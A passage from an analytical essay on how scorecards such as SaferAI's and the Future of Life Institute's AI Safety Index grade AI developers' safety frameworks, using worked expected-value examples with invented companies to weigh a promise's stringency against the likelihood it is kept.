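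Firm wording is also poor evidence that a promise will last. Anthropic got half marks for its leaders' attitude to risk, partly because it had committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, a commitment it has since dropped.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on the judgement of its reviewers. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. They could weigh the indicators within an area however they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas. Anthropic came first overall with 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), used evidence from before Anthropic's version 3, so the two editions allow a rough comparison of grades before and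 after that version.

| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade for framework, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade for framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Anthropic's SaferAI score doesn't reflect version 3, because the researchers assessed version 2.2. The institute's reviewers assessed version 3.2, and Anthropic's grade for its framework rose by one step after the company had dropped its pause commitment. Its overall score fell only from 2.67 to 2.66.

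The higher grade does not show that the reviewers liked the change. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommends that the company reverse it. The grade may have risen for other reasons. By the summer, reviewers could also read Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation and came out after the earlier edition's cut-off date. Two reviewers had also left the panel and one had joined. On a panel of seven, replacing one reviewer with another whose grade differs by two full letters moves the average by about 0.3, which is most of the gap between a C+ and a B-.

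The index has no set way to count broken promises. Its scale for frameworks runs from an F for "no credible framework" to an A for a comprehensive one with clear thresholds and strong accountability, but doesn't cover whether companies follow their frameworks. Reviewers were free to mark a company down for retreating from its commitments, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much this lowered its grade. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether companies kept their promise at Seoul to publish a framework. Some companies without a framework got a little credit in the frameworks area for having signed general safety commitments.

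### The expected value of a promise

A grader could instead treat a promise as a bet with two outcomes and work out its average value:

V = p·s + (1 − p)·x

Here *s* is the promise's stringency, on a scale where 1 means removing all the risk in question. *p* is the likelihood of fulfilment, which graders can estimate from base rates and what they know about the company. *x* is the net value of a promise that fails. Useful work done before the developer gives up raises *x*, and harm to people who relied on the promise lowers it, so *x* can be negative.

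Suppose Alder promises to keep out state attackers, which would remove 0.8 of the risk, and Birch promises to keep out criminals, which would remove 0.3. Birch has a 90% chance of keeping its promise and would remove none of the risk if it failed, so its promise scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. If Alder has a probability *p* of keeping its promise and would still remove a share *x* of the risk if it failed, its promise scores higher than Birch's when *p* is above (0.27 − *x*) / (0.8 − *x*).

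| Net value of Alder's promise if it fails (*x*) | Alder scores higher if its *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0 | 34% |
| −0.1 | 41% |

Alder's promise can therefore be the better one even if Alder is more likely than not to fail. If Birch's failures had the same value as Alder's, the top and bottom thresholds in the table would become 26% and 40%. This change is small because Birch rarely fails.

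At a 40% chance of being kept, Alder's promise scores 0.32 if failure is harmless, which is higher than Birch's score, but only 0.26 if *x* is −0.1, which is lower. In this range the ranking depends on *x*, and there is little evidence about *x*. At much lower odds, Alder could match Birch only if most of its score came from *x*. If Alder had a 10% chance, the rough forecast given earlier for Anthropic's pause commitment, its failed promise would have to be worth at least 0.21 to match Birch, about a quarter of what the promise would achieve if kept.

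Companies can also make both kinds of promise at once. Anthropic's old policy contained both the pause commitment and the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic still promises. In the same invented units, say the protections score 0.27, and the pause commitment would remove a further 0.5 of the risk but has a 10% chance of surviving. Dropping the pause commitment then loses 0.05, which is worthwhile only if *x*, the score for leaving it in place and later failing to keep it, is below about −0.06. So the low odds of a pause don't justify removing the commitment by themselves. The case for removing it depends on the harm it does in the meantime, such as misleading recruits or tempting staff to find that a model is below a threshold, and on what the company offers in return.

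The score should also count only the risk reduction that a promise adds. If Alder and Birch would each have removed 0.2 of the risk without promising anything, Birch's promise adds 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while Alder's adds 0.6 if it succeeds. With *x* at zero, Alder now scores higher if its chance of success is above 15%. Graders can't observe what a company would have done without the promise, but even a rough guess would stop them from giving full credit for work that was going to happen anyway.

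### Averages, products and exponents

The formula that Alaga and colleagues sketched weights effectiveness, adherence and assurance and then multiplies them. They wanted to discourage low marks in any category, which an average can hide. They say a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not be praiseworthy. If an A is worth 5 and an F 0, this framework averages 3.6 across the seven criteria, between a C and a B, but multiplying the categories gives zero because its effectiveness is zero.

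If adherence is a probability *p*, multiplying it by effectiveness *s* gives the expected value of a framework that is worth *s* if its developer follows it and nothing otherwise. An average of the two has no such interpretation, and would give half marks to a perfect framework that its developer was certain to ignore.

The weights in the suggested formula can't do what a reader might expect, though. If a grader doubles the weight on effectiveness, every framework's score doubles and the ranking stays the same, just as converting prices from pounds to pence doesn't change which shop is cheaper. To make effectiveness matter more in a product, the grader has to raise it to a power. Consider one framework with 0.9 for effectiveness and 0.2 for adherence, and another with 0.5 for both:

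| Method | Framework with 0.9 and 0.2 | Framework with 0.5 and 0.5 | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.55 | 0.50 | The ambitious one |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.25 | The balanced one |
| Product with effectiveness squared | 0.162 | 0.125 | The ambitious one |

The ranking switches when the exponent on effectiveness passes about 1.56. A grader who chose 2 because it sounded reasonable would have picked the winner without giving any reason for preferring it. There can be a good reason, for example if removing 90% of the risk is worth far more than 1.8 times as much as removing 50%. But it would be clearer to state that judgement when estimating *s* than to leave it implicit in an exponent.

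Multiplying letter grades causes another problem, because the ranking can depend on how the letters are numbered. Suppose one framework has an A for effectiveness and an F for adherence, and another has an E for both. If the grader numbers the letters from 0 to 5, the products are 0 and 1, and the second framework scores higher. If the grader numbers them from 1 to 6, the products are 6 and 4, and the first scores higher. Averages don't have this problem, because adding 1 to every mark adds 1 to every average. Anyone who wants to multiply should ask graders for a probability of fulfilment instead of converting a letter into one.

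It is also doubtful that assurance belongs in the product. A framework that outsiders can't check may still protect them if the company follows it. Poor assurance should make graders less sure of their other marks, and perhaps lower their estimate of *p*, because a company that nobody is watching can break its commitments more easily. Also multiplying by assurance would count the same weakness twice. If two frameworks both have 0.8 for effectiveness and adherence, but one has 0.9 for assurance and the other 0.3, the first would score three times as high.

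### When ambition lowers the odds

The comparison between Alder and Birch treats each promise as fixed, but a developer can choose anything in between, and its chance of success will usually fall as it aims higher. Suppose the relationship is p = 1 − s². This is an invented curve, but it gives a promise like Birch's a 91% chance and one like Alder's a 36% chance, which is close to the figures above. If failures are worth nothing, the scores are:

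| Stringency | Likelihood of fulfilment | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 91% | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.38 |
| 0.58 | 66% | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 36% | 0.29 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0 |

The best promise on this curve has a stringency of about 0.58 and scores much higher than either Alder's or Birch's. More generally, making a promise slightly more demanding raises its score as long as the likelihood of fulfilment falls by a smaller percentage than the stringency rises. The value of failure, *x*, changes the best stringency only a little here, to 0.61 if *x* is 0.1 and to 0.54 if *x* is −0.1.

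Nobody knows the real curve relating a promise's stringency to *p*, the likelihood that it is kept, and the curve surely differs between safeguards. For example, Anthropic abandoned an easy promise to define ASL-4 but delivered the difficult filters for ASL-3. A grader should therefore estimate *p* for each promise separately, and use the general tendency for ambitious promises to be kept less often only as a starting point. A formula that lowered *p* for every ambitious promise would have underrated the filters.

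### Partial work and missing pieces

Developers often deliver part of what they promised. Suppose Alder has a 40% chance of securing its model against states and another 40% chance of securing it only against criminals, which removes 0.3 of the risk. Its promise is then worth 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.44, compared with 0.32 if every failure counts as zero. To include this partial success in the formula, we can set *x* to 0.2, the average value of the cases in which Alder fails.

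This is better than relaxing the definition of fulfilment. For instance, Anthropic's high-security prototype missed the goal as first written, although the company had done most of the work. A grader can record both facts by marking a failure with a high *x*. Calling the prototype a success because it was close would make it harder to fail the next company that comes close.

Security commitments need more cautious scoring, because thieves choose the easiest way in. Suppose Alder needs ten separate measures to keep out state attackers, and has an independent 90% chance of completing each. On average it will complete nine, but its chance of completing all ten is only about 35%. If the measures are worthless unless all ten work, its promise scores 0.28, barely better than Birch's. A grader who gave credit for each completed measure would score it 0.72.

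Scorecards that average many separate marks tend to overrate an incomplete defence, though such a defence usually has some value, since closing nine routes out of ten at least forces a thief to find the tenth. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* sometimes takes the higher of two marks, where either of two practices would achieve the same goal. It could equally take the lowest mark where a safeguard depends on every part working.

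### Uncertain estimates

Two reasonable graders might put Alder's likelihood of fulfilment at 20% and 60%. If they are equally likely to be right, the expected score is the same as at 40%, because the formula is linear in *p*. Uncertainty about *p* therefore doesn't by itself lower a promise's score, but it does make the ranking less reliable. With *x* at zero, Alder's promise scores 0.16 on one grader's estimate and 0.48 on the other's, so the graders would disagree about whether it ranks above Birch's, which scores 0.27. Publishing that range would give readers more information than publishing the midpoint, 0.32.

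A legislator might sensibly plan with the lower figure. If Alder's promise is the only thing protecting the public from a dangerous model, overestimating it could be much worse than underestimating it. A job applicant who is only comparing two employers can use the middle of the range.

Multiplying a promise's average stringency by the average likelihood of its being kept can also give too high a score when developers are most likely to break the promise in the situations where it matters most. Suppose Alder's promise is equally likely to fall due in a calm market or in the middle of a race. In a calm market, it would remove 0.6 of the risk, and Alder has a 60% chance of keeping it. In a race, it would remove all of the risk, but Alder has only a 20% chance of keeping it. The average stringency is 0.8 and the average likelihood is 40%, so multiplying them gives 0.32. Scoring each situation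 separately gives 0.36 and 0.20, which average 0.28. Pause commitments probably have this problem more than most promises, because a race makes them both more valuable and harder to keep.

### Easy promises and copied wording

Once a scorecard matters to companies, some will write their frameworks to score well on it. SaferAI's scale gives 10% to a framework that barely acknowledges a criterion and 25% to one that partially addresses it with limited information. A framework that barely acknowledged all 65 criteria would score 10%, more than Cohere's. One that partially addressed them all would score 25% and come third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta. A company could score even higher by copying the strongest passages from its competitors' frameworks.

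The researchers acknowledge that public grading could encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for the sake of their reputation. They also found that a company outside the five leading developers got the top mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. One possible explanation they give is that companies further from the frontier can publish ambitious commitments more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, scored 38% for governance, compared with Google DeepMind's 12%. G42 may be better governed, but readers can't tell from the text of a framework.

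Copied promises should get a low expected-value score, because a company that hasn't prepared to keep them will have a low *p*. Easy promises are more likely to inflate the score. A developer could add ten promises to publish reports, each almost certain to be kept and removing practically no risk. If graders are reluctant to give a stringency of zero, give each promise 0.05 instead, and add up the scores, the ten promises score about 0.5 in total, more than Alder's promise to keep out states. Graders can avoid this by estimating how much risk the whole framework removes, which also avoids double-counting when two safeguards address the same threat.

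A developer can also wait for a good grade and then weaken the commitment that earned it, which no scoring formula can prevent if it is applied only once.

### Keeping the grades separate

The simplest remedy is to keep the grades separate, as Alaga and colleagues advise. For Anthropic's version 3, a grader could mark the stringency of the industry recommendations, the stringency of the company's own commitments, and the likelihood that it will meet those commitments. Readers would then see how far the company's plans fall short of what it thinks safety requires, without mistaking the recommendations for promises.

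Separate marks suit people who think developers should promise only what they can deliver. They let a company say openly how far its plans fall short without losing marks for promises it never made. They would also give Birch the high reliability mark it has earned. But most readers will probably still average the marks in their heads. Printing the expected-value score beside the separate marks, with the *s*, *p* and *x* used to calculate it, would at least give those readers a better way to combine them.

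### A minimum stringency

People who think commitments should match what safety requires will object that reliability cannot make up for an inadequate safeguard. They could give a failing grade to any framework below a minimum stringency. With a minimum of 0.5, Birch's framework would fail even if Birch were certain to keep it.

Graders would have to decide where to set the minimum, and the frameworks offer little guidance. Every company in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% for defining, in terms that outsiders can verify, how much risk it would accept. A minimum also creates a new way to game the rubric. Birch could rewrite its promise to reach a stringency of 0.5 without intending to do any more work. If this cut the likelihood of fulfilment to 20%, the promise's value would fall from 0.27 to 0.10, but Birch would go from a fail to a pass.

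A minimum therefore works best when something else makes fulfilment likely, so it also suits people who want commitments to have legal force. A legislature can back a minimum with a penalty large enough to make most companies comply, whereas a grader can only publish a bad mark.

### Penalties for late relaxation

Graders could deduct marks from a developer that weakens a promise shortly before it falls due. The deduction could be zero for a change made six months ahead and grow as the deadline approaches. Under this rule, Anthropic would have lost marks in May 2025 for narrowing its insider standard eight days before the standard took effect. This remedy, too, appeals to people who want commitments to have legal force, because it works like a notice period or a fine but doesn't need a government.

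The size of the penalty matters as much as its timing. Suppose graders deduct 0.2 whenever a promise fails because the developer relaxed it late, and all of Alder's and Birch's failures happen this way. If graders include the expected deduction in their scores from the start, Alder, with a 40% chance of keeping its promise, drops from 0.32 to 0.20, and Birch drops from 0.27 to 0.25. Birch now scores higher, and a developer that cares about its grade will promise less. Legal penalties discourage ambitious promises in the same way.

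It would be better to apply the deduction only after a late relaxation has happened than to include it in the original score. Graders should also waive it if an independent reviewer who has seen the company's evidence agrees that the old requirement was mistaken. If they have already lowered their estimates of *p* for the company's other promises because of the relaxation, they shouldn't penalise those promises again.

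### Regrading when commitments fall due

When a promise falls due, graders can replace their estimate of *p* with what happened. Alder's score rises from 0.32 to 0.8 if it keeps its promise, and otherwise becomes whatever the failed attempt was worth. Developers then have less to gain from making impressive promises they don't intend to keep, because a later grade will reflect whether they kept them.

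Regrading is particularly useful to people who think demanding commitments should depend on what rivals do, because nobody can know in advance whether an escape clause will apply. Such conditions can also mislead a grader. GovAI notes that version 3 of Anthropic's policy starts from weaker safeguards than the old policy did. A grader who marked only the starting point would record a large fall in stringency, even though the two policies could require similar things in some situations.

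Scoring each situation separately is better. Suppose Alder adds an escape clause that applies if a rival is careless. Because Alder no longer has to fear waiting alone, its chance of keeping the promise when its rivals are careful rises from 40% to 70%. If a rival is careless, Alder lowers its safeguards to a level that removes 0.2 of the risk. With an even chance that all relevant rivals are careful, the promise scores 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.38, compared with 0.32 without the clause. The clause improves the score only if the chance of careful rivals is above one third, and in a crowded industry it may well be lower. Once the promise falls due, graders can check which situation Alder was in and whether it did what the text required.

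To weigh a promise's stringency against the likelihood that it will be kept, graders have to save the promise as first written and record when it falls due. Regular editions of a scorecard aren't enough, because a grader who marks only the latest text in each edition could give good grades to a series of promises that were all changed or dropped before they fell due. In its index, the Future of Life Institute graded version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy on evidence up to 3 June 2026, but version 3.3 had taken effect a week earlier. Anthropic then narrowed its research threshold in version 3.4 the same month the index came out.
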